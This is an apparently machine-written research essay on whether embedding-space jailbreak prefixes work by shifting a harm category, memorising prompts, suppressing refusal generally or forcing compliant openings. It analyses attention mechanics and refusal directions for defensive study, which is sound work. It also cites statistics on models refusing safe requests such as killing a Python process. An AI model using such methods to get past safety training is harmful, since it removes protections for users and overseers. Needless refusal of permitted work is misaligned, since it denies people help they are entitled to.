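# Do embedding-space jailbreaks steer a concept or memorise prompts?

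## The claim and its rival explanations

A learned prefix is a short run of vectors that a researcher optimises by gradient descent and feeds to a language model along with a request, while the model's weights stay fixed. Some learned prefixes stop a model from refusing requests it would normally turn down. The literature calls this an embedding-space jailbreak, a jailbreak being any input that gets a model past its safety training. It is well established that these prefixes work, but much less clear how. One proposal is that a prefix shifts how the model represents a whole category of content, so that the model stops refusing any request in that category. A more modest explanation is that the prefix has only stored fixes for the prompts it was trained on. There are other explanations too, and most of the evidence offered for the first proposal fits several of the alternatives equally well.

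### From text to representations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its basic operation is to assign a probability to each possible next token given the tokens so far (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). For example, a programmer whose program has hung might ask, "How can I kill a Python process?" The model splits the question into tokens and looks up an embedding for each, which is the vector that represents the token as input to the model. In the Llama models, an embedding has between 2,048 and 16,384 numbers, depending on the size of the model (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, 2025).

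The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the usual view, in which each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and each component in a layer takes that vector as input and adds its output back to it. A representation is the value of this vector at one position and one layer. Attention heads are the components that carry information between positions, and only from earlier positions to later ones. The representation at "kill" can therefore contain information from "How can I" but not from "Python", which comes later, so whatever distinguishes this question from one about murder has to appear at a later position. A vector placed before the whole question can influence every position in it.

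Researchers often describe representations by directions, a direction being a unit vector along which some property varies. The simplest way to find one is to take a set of prompts A with the property and a set B without it, and subtract the averages:

r = mean of h(x) over A − mean of h(x) over B

where h(x) is the representation of prompt x. Scaled to unit length, r is the difference-of-means direction. The subtraction yields a vector for any two sets of prompts, sensible or not, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) is candid that the practice rests on an assumption: that networks encode high-level concepts in low-dimensional linear subspaces even though the networks themselves are often nonlinear. A concept cluster is a looser notion, the region of representation space that requests about one category of content occupy.

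Models learn to refuse in a later stage of training. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, describe the purpose as training a model to decline inappropriate or unsupported requests instead of complying with everything. This training can also make models refuse safe requests. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, and paired "kill a Python process" with the unsafe "kill a person". Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts under its original system prompt and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to "lexical overfitting", an oversensitivity to certain words. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) reproduces a small Llama 2 model's reply to the Python question, which is an apology and a statement that it cannot assist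 with illegal or harmful activities. GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the safe prompts in the XSTest comparison, so the example doesn't represent models in general. It is useful because it lets one reason about refused requests without harming anyone.

### Individual and universal prefixes

Learned prefixes began as an efficient way to adapt a model to a task. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) called them soft prompts and defined them as vectors learned from labelled examples while the language model stays frozen. One model can then serve many tasks, with a different prefix for each. *Concept Tokens* (2026) gives essentially the same definition. The vectors need not match the embedding of any real token, so nobody can type them into a chat window. Using them requires direct access to the model's inputs, which in practice means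 a model with open weights.

The distinction between individual and universal prefixes comes from *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024). An individual prefix is optimised for a single request, such as the Python question. A universal prefix is one set of vectors optimised for many requests together, such as "How do I kill a Linux daemon?" and "How do I execute a script at startup?", in the hope that it will also work on requests outside the set. Schwinn and colleagues put their vectors after the request, not before it. Because tokens cannot attend to later ones, vectors in that position cannot change the representations of the request's own tokens, only those of the tokens that follow. A learned input can therefore change how a model represents the word "kill" only if it comes before the word.

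Both names describe how the vectors were optimised, from which we can't infer how many requests they work on. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied a method related to the learned prefix, in which a string of ordinary tokens is appended to a request. They produced 1,200 of these strings on a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, each optimised for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions and the strongest on 20–60%, so a string optimised for only one request can still be partly universal.

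### What the claim would have to mean

Saraswatula, Balabhadra and Dhinakar (2025) state the claim most directly in *MSE-Break*, a workshop paper that describes their soft prompt as "concept-specific but prompt-general". A concept here is a subject of harmful requests, such as narcotics. They report success rates above 90%, where the success rate is the share of normally refused requests that the model answers when the soft prompt is added as a prefix. "Prompt-general" means within-category transfer, or success on unseen requests from the category used in training. "Concept-specific" has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading describes only the training procedure, in which each soft prompt targeted one concept. The strong reading is a claim about the inside of the model, that the soft prompt works because of something it does to that concept and would not affect requests about other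 concepts.

In their poster for the same work, Saraswatula and colleagues add that embeddings of a harmful concept are linearly separable between refused and accepted contexts, meaning a flat boundary divides the two groups. They also describe a prefix that made a model consistently take "bomb" to mean "bunny", which illustrates what steering a concept might be. For the Python question, the equivalent would be a prefix that moves the model's representation of "kill" from near violence to near system administration, so that the model has nothing to refuse.

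To test such a story one needs it in a sharper form. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) sets a reasonable standard for single directions: adding a direction that mediates a behaviour should induce the behaviour, and ablating it, that is, removing the representation's component along it, should suppress the behaviour. The standard carries over to prefixes. Write h(x) for the representation of request x without the prefix and h(p, x) for the representation at the same position and layer with prefix p in place. The shift is then

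Δ(x) = h(p, x) − h(x)

and "p steers the cluster C" should mean at least the following. For requests in C, including unseen ones, Δ(x) has a large component along some common direction v. For requests outside C that component is small. Adding v to the representations of requests in C, with no prefix present, makes the model answer them; ablating v while the prefix is present brings the refusals back. A matched random control, the same intervention with a random direction of equal length, does neither. If the shift is there but the interventions fail, v is a by-product. If the interventions succeed but requests outside C shift just as much, the prefix steers something, though not a concept cluster.

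A prefix could also change behaviour without changing how the model represents the request. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) finds that a harmless 256-vector prefix that improves a model's mathematics works mainly through response tokens attending to it directly, and much less by changing how the model represents the question. A jailbreak prefix might work the same way, in which case refusals could vanish while the question's representations stayed roughly the same.

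### Five explanations

Suppose a researcher optimises a prefix on twelve over-refused questions about stopping and starting computer programs, including the Python question, and the model answers them all. Four kinds of request are worth watching: the training prompts; unseen questions of the same kind; over-refused questions of another kind, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?" (also from XSTest); and harmless questions that the model answers without the prefix, such as how to sort a list. At least five explanations of how the prefix works are possible.

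The first explanation is that the prefix works as a lookup, holding something like a separate fix for each training prompt and none for any other request. A vector of 2,048 numbers at 16 bits each holds 32,768 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17, so the ceiling is roughly 1,931 tokens per vector. Kuratov and colleagues came surprisingly close to such figures in practice. With a single learned vector in front, Llama 3.1 8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens, and up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, where the model's knowledge of English is little help. However, they trained a fresh vector for each text. A lookup for a dozen prompts must also select the right fix for the request that follows, and their experiment does not show that a prefix can do this. Still, capacity alone gives no reason to dismiss memorisation. If the prefix is a lookup, it should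 succeed on the training prompts, perhaps on close paraphrases of them, and nowhere else.

The second explanation, a category shift, is the claim itself. If it is right, the jailbreak should work about as often on unseen questions about computer processes as on the training prompts, and the model should still refuse the fish question. The model should also read harmless requests correctly unless they touch the category, in which case it could misread them as in the bunny example.

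The prefix might instead suppress refusal on every subject. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) makes this quite plausible, since it reports one direction whose removal disables refusal of harmful requests. The Python and fish questions would then both get answers, and the answer to the list-sorting question would not change.

A fourth possibility is that the prefix works by changing the first words of the reply. Refusals tend to start with stock phrases such as "I cannot", and *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) presents evidence that safety training changes a model's output distribution mostly over the first few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats this as a known property of current models. A prefix that forced a compliant opening could therefore lead the model to answer any request. If so, the same agreeable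 opening would also appear in replies to harmless requests, even when it did not suit the question.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how this could happen internally, though it studies a different kind of forced opening. It compares models' responses to the same hazardous-knowledge questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form. In open-ended form, the probability of a refusal token built up gradually from around layer 11. When instructed to reply with a letter, the models settled on the letter in a few middle layers, the refusal signal never formed, and they almost never refused, whether the questions were about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Disabling ten attention heads that promote the answer letters in Llama 3.1 8B raised the probability of a refusal token from below 0.01 to about 0.05 on questions that the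 model usually refuses in open-ended form. Disabling random heads from the same layers had little effect. The recovery was modest, and it was weaker in the second model, Qwen3 8B. But the manipulation is unrelated to the subject of the question, as the forced-opening explanation requires.

Ben-Tov and colleagues found evidence against the crudest version of this explanation, that the appended string only makes the model begin its reply with agreeing words. They supplied those words themselves, then blocked attention from the string to the template tokens just before the reply. For most strings, over 60% of the successful attacks then failed, so those strings were evidently doing more than supplying an opening. The experiment doesn't establish whether the same is true of learned prefixes.

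The last explanation is that the jailbreak disrupts the model in an unspecific way. Refusal may be fragile enough that many large perturbations break it, and *The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) reports that even steering along directions with benign meanings can raise compliance with harmful requests. Optimisation would then have found a perturbation that happens to work on the training prompts. It would work inconsistently on other harmful requests, with no pattern by category, and would probably make answers to harmless requests worse.

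The table sets out the predictions. "Baseline" means the success rate without any prefix.

| Explanation | Training prompts | Unseen requests, same category | Requests from other categories | Harmless requests the model answers anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lookup | High success | Baseline, except for near-copies of training prompts | Baseline | No change |
| 2. Category shift | High success | High success | Baseline | No change, except misreadings where a request touches the category |
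| 3. Refusal suppression | High success | High success | High success | No change |
| 4. Forced opening | High success | High success; some answers may lapse into refusal midway | Same as for unseen requests in the category | The same compliant opening, even where it does not fit |
| 5. Unspecific disturbance | High success, because optimisation selects for it | Above baseline, but patchy | About as patchy as within the category | Errors, drift or incoherence |

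Published results most readily fill the column for unseen requests in the same category, but that column does the least to distinguish the explanations. Success there is evidence against a lookup but leaves the other four explanations viable. Suppose, for illustration, that high within-category success has a probability of 0.9 under a category shift, 0.9 under refusal suppression and 0.05 under a lookup. Observing that success multiplies the odds of a category shift over a lookup by 18, but doesn't change the odds of a category shift over refusal suppression. Testing more requests about computer processes won't help separate those two, because success on each request is equally likely under both.

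Schwinn and colleagues optimised universal attacks on half of a general collection of harmful instructions and tested them on the other half. The success rate was close to 100%, counting a request as answered if any one of several attempts succeeded. This is strong evidence that the attacks do more than memorise individual prompts, but it doesn't show whether the effect is specific to a category, because no category was held out.

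Across-category transfer, meaning success on requests from categories not used in training, is more informative, but a prefix can fail to transfer simply because models refuse some subjects more firmly than others. In the XSTest results, Llama 2 fully refused 96% of the safe questions that mention violence in a harmless setting such as a video game, and 12% of those about public figures and places. A prefix that suppresses refusal generally but weakly could therefore work on the less firmly refused categories and fail on the rest, which would make it look category-specific. One can check for this by training a prefix on each of several categories and testing it on all the others. If the prefix for A fails on B and the prefix for B fails on A, uneven firmness is no longer a good explanation.

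Examining the model's internal representations does not settle the question by itself either. Joad and colleagues find that different kinds of refusal have geometrically distinct directions, but that steering along any of them changes how often the model refuses in nearly the same way. A prefix could therefore move representations along a direction that looks specific to one category, yet suppress refusal in general. Likewise, in the multiple-choice experiment, the representations of hazardous questions in Llama 3.1 8B had a cosine similarity to the refusal direction of about 0.035 when the model was told to answer with a letter, compared with 0.11–0.12 when the questions were open-ended. That instruction concerns the format of the answer, but a reader who saw only those figures might well infer that it targets refusal.

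The five explanations are not mutually exclusive. A prefix might both force an opening and weaken refusal, or shift one category strongly and all the others a little. Each row of the table describes a pure case, so for a real prefix we should ask how much of its effect each explanation accounts for.

### Why it matters for defences

How much protection a defender gains by blocking a working prefix, or by training the model to resist it, depends on how the prefix works. If it is a lookup, the defence covers only a handful of prompts. If it shifts a category, the defence may cover that category but will have to be repeated for the next. If it suppresses refusal in general, every category shares one weak point, and hardening that mechanism could protect them all. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found that a vector extracted from one class of jailbreaks also made dissimilar classes less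 effective, which suggests a common mechanism, though they do not show that learned prefixes share it. If the prefix forces the opening of the response, a different defence is needed, such as the one in *ShallowDefend*, which spreads the effect of safety training over a stage of assessment before the model commits to an answer. If the prefix is an unspecific disturbance, only general robustness would be enough.

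On any of these accounts, blocking one set of vectors does little good if an attacker can optimise another. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) compared several defences, but had to limit how much of each embedding the attacker could alter, because without the limit the attacks essentially always succeeded against all of them.

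## What a learned prefix can change inside a transformer

A learned prefix can change the representation of a request only through attention, because only attention heads carry information between positions.

### One vector and one attention head

At each position i, an attention head scores every position that i can see, namely i itself and the ones before it. It turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, multiplies the representation at each visible position by a fixed matrix W_V, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. Call the head's output at token i of an ordinary request t_i. If a single prefix vector s now stands in front of the request, token i gives it some weight a_i, and the weights on the request's own tokens all shrink by the same factor, 1 − a_i, to make room. The new output is

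t_i′ = a_i W_V s + (1 − a_i) t_i

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) derive this formula in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* and show that the vector W_V s does not depend on the request. The head therefore moves every token of every request towards the same point, and the request influences only how far each token moves. They checked the formula on a head in the first layer of LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model, and the outputs with a prefix matched the predicted ones.

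The size of the shift can vary greatly between tokens. Suppose a_i is 0.30 at tokens that name the concept, such as "Python" and "process" in the over-refused question about killing a Python process, and 0.02 at all other tokens. Suppose also that W_V s has length 10 and that the head's ordinary output has a component of 1 along that direction at every token. With the prefix, the component rises to 0.30 × 10 + 0.70 × 1 = 3.7 at the concept tokens, a shift of 2.7, and to 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.18 elsewhere, a shift of 0.18. In "What's the best way to gut a fish?" no token names the concept, so every token shifts by 0.18. If a later component of the model responds only to values above 2, it will respond to the Python question and not to the fish question. A single fixed direction would then affect only one category, as the category-shift explanation requires.

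The formula doesn't favour that explanation, though. If a_i were 0.30 at the last token before the reply, whatever the subject of the request, the same vector W_V s would act on every request and the prefix could suppress refusal in general. For a single head, the two explanations differ in how a_i varies across requests, which a researcher with access to the model can read directly from the attention weights.

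The size of a_i depends on a competition. Let z_i be the score that token i gives to the prefix, and Z_i the sum of the exponentiated scores it gives to the request tokens it can see. Then

a_i / (1 − a_i) = exp(z_i) / Z_i

Going from 0.02 to 0.30 multiplies the left-hand side by 21, so if Z_i is the same for both, the prefix's score must be higher at a concept token by ln 21, or about 3. In the first layer, z_i depends only on the token's own embedding and position. The prefix would get the same score at the word "process" in a question about grief as in one about Python, so a gate in the first layer selects words, not categories. In later layers, the representation at "process" includes context from "kill" and "Python", so the score can depend on the subject of the question.

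Z_i also tends to grow with the length of the request. If Z_i doubles, a prefix weight of 0.30 falls to about 0.18. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this competition is the main reason why methods of this kind do badly on modern models, since a long prefix can leave too little attention for the input, or the reverse. In transfer tests, a prefix optimised on short questions might fail on a long one from the same category because it receives less attention, and the failure would look like memorisation.

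The prefix also reduces the head's ordinary output from t_i to (1 − a_i) t_i, a 30% loss at the concept tokens in the example. If that head normally carries the evidence that a request is dangerous, the prefix could weaken that evidence without adding anything meaningful of its own. The full shift is a_i (W_V s − t_i), which points in nearly the same direction for all requests only where W_V s is large compared with t_i.

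### Several vectors, heads and layers

With n prefix vectors, each token divides its attention among them:

t_i′ = a_i1 W_V s_1 + … + a_in W_V s_n + (1 − a_i1 − … − a_in) t_i

The direction can now vary too. Suppose tokens about computing give a weight of 0.25 to s_1 and 0.05 to s_2, while tokens about cooking do the reverse. The total is 0.30 for both, but the two groups of tokens move in different directions. So one prefix can contain two separate category shifts, and a universal prefix optimised on ten categories could in principle contain ten. It would then look like general refusal suppression in any test limited to those ten categories.

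In practice, prefixes seem to use little of this freedom. Petrov and colleagues trained a ten-vector prefix on emotion classification with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and recorded how the last token of each input divided its attention among the ten vectors. In the first layer the division was almost the same for every input, so the ten vectors acted as one. In the third layer, attention to three of the vectors varied widely between inputs. They suspect that each vector must both attract attention and point in a useful direction, and that these two requirements compete. Wang and colleagues report a related pattern in Qwen2.5 3B, where a 32-vector prefix changed the last layer's attention outputs along fewer dimensions than their own method did.

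Neither result rules out a category gate. In the GPT-2 measurement, Petrov and colleagues rescaled the attention on the ten vectors to sum to one. This removed the total weight on the prefix, which the gate in the example depends on.

The formulas also describe only a single head. A layer sums the outputs of many heads, each with its own W_V and attention weights, so even one prefix vector can add several directions within a layer, each scaled by a different attention weight. Treating the prefix's effect as one constant direction is therefore only an approximation for a layer, although it is exact for a single head.

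Researchers optimise a learned prefix's vectors only at the input, and the model computes the prefix's representations in every later layer. The prefix comes before the request and cannot attend to it, so these representations are the same for every request. The formula therefore holds in each layer, with s replaced by that layer's own fixed vector. Petrov and colleagues mostly study prefix-tuning, a stronger method in which researchers optimise separate vectors for every layer. Any limit on prefix-tuning also applies to a learned prefix, but a learned prefix may lack some of the abilities of prefix-tuning.

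### What one layer rules out

The weights on the request's tokens all shrink by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose that at "process" a head gives "kill" a weight of 0.40 and "Python" a weight of 0.20. With a_i = 0.30, these become 0.28 and 0.14, still two to one. Within that layer, no prefix can raise the head's weight on "Python" relative to its weight on "kill". Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the attention scores.

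Petrov and colleagues show the consequences in toy models. They trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning all its weights for descending order gave 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning gave 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and a prefix could not reverse that. Prefixes did much better when the model had already learned the task. Another small model was trained on four tasks (sorting in either order, adding one, adding two) without being told which one to do, and it got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix for one of the tasks raised accuracy on that task to 90–98%. Without a prefix, the attention outputs at the last input token did not indicate the coming answer, but with prefixes they formed a separate cluster for each task. Petrov and colleagues describe the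 added vector as a "task selector".

A chat model already both answers and refuses, so a jailbreak only needs to select between the two. Petrov and colleagues similarly take the success of adversarial prompts as a sign that alignment training masks undesirable skills without removing them. The analogy fits refusal suppression at least as well as a category shift, since the selector acted the same way on every input. But it is only an analogy, drawn from tiny models that handle digits.

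### Depth and the dispute over attention patterns

The limit loosens as soon as there is a second layer, because the outputs that the prefix has changed are now the inputs. Petrov and colleagues work out a simplified two-layer case, leaving out everything between the two attention layers. Write μ for W_V s and H for the matrix that determines the second layer's scores, with constants absorbed. The score that token i gives to token j becomes

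a_i a_j μᵀHμ + a_j (1 − a_i) t_iᵀHμ + a_i (1 − a_j) μᵀHt_j + (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j) t_iᵀHt_j

Without the prefix, the score would be t_iᵀHt_j alone. Suppose i is the last token of the request, with a_i = 0.02 and t_iᵀHμ = −10. The term a_j (1 − a_i) t_iᵀHμ then lowers the score of a concept token, where a_j = 0.30, by 2.94, and that of any other token by 0.20. Because the head exponentiates the scores, this term alone would cut attention to the concept tokens, relative to the rest, by a factor of about 15. A prefix that cannot redirect attention in one layer could therefore greatly reduce the next layer's attention to the words that name the concept.

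This is still less than fine-tuning can do. Apart from the weights a_i and a_j, each added term depends on the content of at most one of the two tokens, whereas fine-tuning can change how pairs of tokens interact. Petrov and colleagues compared a prefix with LoRA, a method that makes small low-rank changes to the model's weights, in a four-layer model. The task was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs. With the same number of trainable parameters, LoRA reached 92% and the prefix 0%.

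Wang and colleagues object that the limit describes shallow transformers but not deep ones. They took the last-layer attention weights of models such as Llama 2 7B Chat, removed the weights on the prefix and rescaled the rest. The resulting pattern clearly differed from the original model's. They also compared representations in layer 18 of Qwen2.5 3B with and without prefixes, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical representations. The index fell to 0.88 with 16 prefix vectors, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64, compared with 0.998 for LoRA.

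The two papers conflict less than this suggests. The proof by Petrov and colleagues holds a layer's inputs fixed, but in a deep model the prefix changes the last layer's inputs by affecting earlier layers. Their own two-layer derivation predicts that attention patterns there will change, and they leave open how far their limits apply to large pretrained models. It is still disputed why prefix-tuning performs poorly on modern models, and whether an inability to redirect attention is a major cause.

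There is also less evidence for the objection than it implies. The attention maps come from one example in each of two datasets. The similarity figures rest on more data, but they don't measure attention patterns. Wang and colleagues treat them as a close approximation because prefix-tuning modifies only the attention mechanism, yet by the formula for t_i′ a prefix moves a head's outputs even when relative attention stays the same. Both accounts therefore predict falling similarity. A better test would track relative attention layer by layer for many requests, with no change expected in the first layer and growing changes after it. The size of the effect may also differ for a prefix that enters only at the input, since the prefixes Wang and colleagues used had separate vectors in every layer. Still, the direction of the result is plausible, and for a deep model the within-layer limit rules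 out none of the five explanations.

### Could a prefix hold a lookup table?

Petrov and colleagues prove that, in principle, a single prefix vector can be enough to produce any mapping from one input token to one response token. For any vocabulary size V, there is a transformer in which this works. For example, suppose V is 4 and the desired responses to tokens 1, 2, 3 and 4 are tokens 3, 1, 2 and 1. Dividing each response by 4 gives the prefix vector (0.75, 0.25, 0.50, 0.25). If the user enters token 2, one attention head copies the prefix vector and another produces (0, 1, 0, 0), which marks the user's token. Their sum is (0.75, 1.25, 0.50, 0.25). The next layer subtracts 1 from every entry and sets negative results to zero, which leaves (0, 0.25, 0, 0), and the last step converts 0.25 back into token 1.

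There are 4⁴ = 256 such maps. One continuous vector can select any of them, but an ordinary token in the same place could select only four. More prefix vectors allow longer responses, and more layers allow longer inputs. The construction is consistent with the limit on attention because its heads attend to fixed positions regardless of the tokens.

However, the theorem shows only that some transformer works this way, and Petrov and colleagues chose its weights so that it would read a table out of the prefix. A researcher attacking a chat model has to use its existing weights, which come from training on ordinary tokens. Nothing in that training rewards a model for treating an input vector as a table with one entry per request, and Petrov and colleagues say that transformers do not behave like this in practice. The theorem refutes the argument that a prefix is too small or too simple to memorise,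 but it does not show how often optimisation finds a lookup in a real model.

A more general theorem has the same weakness. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any error tolerance, one transformer can approximate every function in a broad class (those whose outputs change at a bounded rate as the inputs change), given the right prefix for each. The proof rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, leaving finitely many functions, and gives each function its own prefix. If the input and output are each a single number rounded to ten levels, there are already 10¹⁰ functions. The prefix serves as an index number, which the constructed weights map to the corresponding function.

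The same paper proves limits on what a prefix can memorise in less favourable transformers. For a given single-layer transformer, there are simple datasets that no prefix of any length can memorise. With one layer, the number of prefix parameters needed to memorise n examples grows at least in proportion to n. For deeper models, the paper gives conditions under which a prefix can memorise only datasets from invertible functions, where different inputs never share an output. This last limit does not necessarily rule out a lookup that sends a dozen requests to the same agreeable opening, because the proofs require the prefix to reproduce the target vectors exactly, while a jailbreak only has to make the right tokens probable enough. The parameter requirement is also no great obstacle for a dozen requests and a vector of 2,048 numbers.

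Experiments on storage are more informative because they use trained models. Kuratov and colleagues found that even Llama 3.2 1B could reproduce up to 316 tokens of random words from one learned vector. Twelve fixes of twenty tokens each total 240 tokens, so a single vector would have room for them. Capacity grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, and 16 vectors were enough for 7,168 tokens in the 1B model. On text from books, one vector accounted for about 426 additional correct tokens in that model, only 22% of the theoretical ceiling.

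Kuratov and colleagues also found that the limit depends on how unpredictable a text is rather than on its length as such. A model reproduces a text perfectly if the text's total cross-entropy, which measures this unpredictability, stays below a threshold that differs between models. Stock phrases have low cross-entropy, so a lookup of standard openings needs even less of the prefix's capacity.

Petrov and colleagues show in a simpler theorem that one vector can make a constructed transformer produce any chosen sequence without user input. The storage experiments are the counterpart of this theorem in trained models. A lookup would need to map inputs to responses, and their theorem about such maps has no counterpart in trained models.

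### A prefix as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, approach the question from the side of training. A model that has learned to predict text from many sources has to infer which source it is dealing with. In the ideal case it behaves like a Bayesian predictor, which averages the predictions appropriate to each task τ, weighted by how probable the task is in light of the text so far:

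P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | text, τ) P(τ | text)

A prefix then works as evidence that shifts the probabilities of the tasks. It can make the model behave ideally on a new task if the target is a single task with nonzero probability under the training distribution. Genewein and colleagues describe two cases in which this may fail. The first is when the target is a mixture of several tasks, because evidence tends to concentrate probability on one of them. The second is when the target requires behaviour unlike anything in training.

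One test used small networks trained to predict flips of coins with random biases. For a coin with a bias of 0.2, six soft vectors produced optimal predictions, while the best sequence of six ordinary tokens did not. The ordinary tokens fell short because they are coin flips, and after six flips an ideal predictor that began with no preference expects heads with probability (h + 1)/8, where h is the number of heads. This probability can be 0.125 or 0.25, but not 0.2. Soft vectors can put the network into states that no sequence of flips produces. They also turned untrained networks into reasonable predictors, but they did not make the pretrained networks optimal for a mixture of two coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8.

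On the Bayesian account, a jailbreak prefix would be evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. It might suggest a forum where people ask how to kill processes, which would be a category shift, or a conversation in which every question gets an answer, which would be refusal suppression. Both are familiar kinds of text. It is much harder to think of a text in which twelve particular questions get answers and others just like them get refusals. This counts only somewhat against a pure lookup, because the experiments used single-layer networks and coin flips, and soft vectors can do more than the theory allows for ordinary tokens.

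### Before or after the request

This assumes that the learned vectors come before the request. The request's tokens cannot attend to vectors placed after them, so those vectors receive a weight of exactly zero, and setting a_i = 0 in the formula gives t_i′ = t_i. The first layer's outputs at the request's tokens are then unchanged, so the second layer's inputs there are unchanged too, and by the same reasoning the shift Δ(x) at those tokens is zero in every layer. Vectors placed before the request always receive some positive weight, though it may be tiny.

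Unlike a prefix, vectors placed after the request can attend to it, so their representations in later layers, and what they pass on to the reply, vary with the request. Petrov and colleagues therefore warn that their results may not apply to soft prompts in that position. They leave open whether such vectors are more expressive than a prefix.

| | Vectors before the request | Vectors after the request |
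|---|---|---|
| Representations of the request's own tokens | Can change | Identical in every layer |
| The vectors' own representations in later layers | The same for every request | Depend on the request |
| Template tokens before the reply, and the reply itself | Can change | Can change |

Placement thus limits what we can conclude from a successful attack. Schwinn and colleagues put their vectors after the request, so the high transfer they obtained has to come from what happens at later positions.

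The placement of the vectors also affects where a researcher should look for a shift. Vectors in either place can change the representation at the last template token before the reply, and a prefix can do so directly, without changing how the model represents the request. A shift measured only at that token could therefore come from refusal suppression, a forced opening or a category shift. The concept tokens are more informative, because if a prefix makes the model represent "kill a Python process" as a harmless request, the change should already appear at "process", before the template and the reply begin.

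## Harm categories, harmfulness and refusal in representation space

A prefix can steer a category only if the model represents that category separately, and steering it will stop refusals only if refusal depends on that part of the representation. Some evidence supports both conditions, but it comes from a handful of models with 2 to 20 billion parameters. The structure researchers find also depends a good deal on which token they measure.

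### From one refusal direction to several

The single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, is the difference-of-means direction r between harmful and harmless instructions. They intervened on it in two ways:

ablation: h′ = h − (h · r) r

steering: h′ = h + αr

where h is a representation and α sets the strength. Steering along r can make a model refuse even harmless instructions, as Joad and colleagues note in summarising the result.

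This result can't show whether harm categories matter, because r averages over harmful instructions on many subjects. It also doesn't establish whether r represents harmfulness, refusal or both. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful instructions and answers most harmless ones, so the two sets differ in both harmfulness and the model's response.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several independent directions that mediate refusal, as well as "concept cones" with more than one dimension, according to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026). A cone contains every combination of a few directions with non-negative weights, so if r₁ and r₂ span one, 0.8r₁ + 0.6r₂ lies in it too. The 2025 paper also showed that directions at right angles are not necessarily independent, since intervening on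 one can still alter the effect of the other. The refusal directions do not necessarily correspond to separate harm categories, because each might act on every kind of request.

### Reasons for refusing and subjects of requests

Joad and colleagues assembled 11 sets of prompts associated with refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, requests too incomplete to answer and requests that treat the model as human. They computed a direction for each set by averaging the representations of 32 prompts at a template token just before the reply and subtracting the average for 32 benign prompts. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4–0.6, and a few pairs were close to orthogonal.

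Those figures suggest well-separated categories, but most of the separation is between different reasons for refusing. Directions for different harmful subjects are much more alike:

| | Hate speech | Crime | Inappropriate topics | Unsupported requests | Incomplete requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Crime | 0.92 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

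The smaller differences between harmful subjects are probably real. Directions from repeated samples of the crime category had an average similarity of 0.99 to one another, compared with 0.92 between crime and hate speech. A unit vector with a similarity of 0.92 to another has a perpendicular component of about 0.4, which a category-specific prefix could in principle use.

Subject matter explains little of the wider pattern. When Joad and colleagues labelled the prompts by subject, the largest subject covered only 12% of the prompts, and politics and law appeared in all 11 sets. They also rewrote prompts to change the reason for refusing while keeping the subject the same. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities and steered Gemma along the resulting direction, the model cited its own limitations in 26 of 50 responses, up from 6. Three rewrites towards safety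 raised safety-style refusals only from 26 to 30–33, and two other rewrites had no measurable effect. On balance, the directions seem to track the reason for a refusal more than its subject. The category-shift explanation, by contrast, is about subjects, such as computer processes or narcotics.

### Do the differences affect behaviour?

Joad and colleagues used 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, and found that all the directions change refusal rates in nearly the same way. At the strength they chose for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse roughly 90% or more of each half.

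Agreement at that strength is not very informative, because the model refuses almost everything. At less than a third of that strength, the directions differed more, and the model refused between 38% and 82% of the benign prompts depending on the direction. The directions for hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics still gave similar refusal rates, at 60–66%. The style of refusal varied clearly between directions. For example, along the direction for requests that treat the model as human, Gemma's refusals always cited its own limitations.

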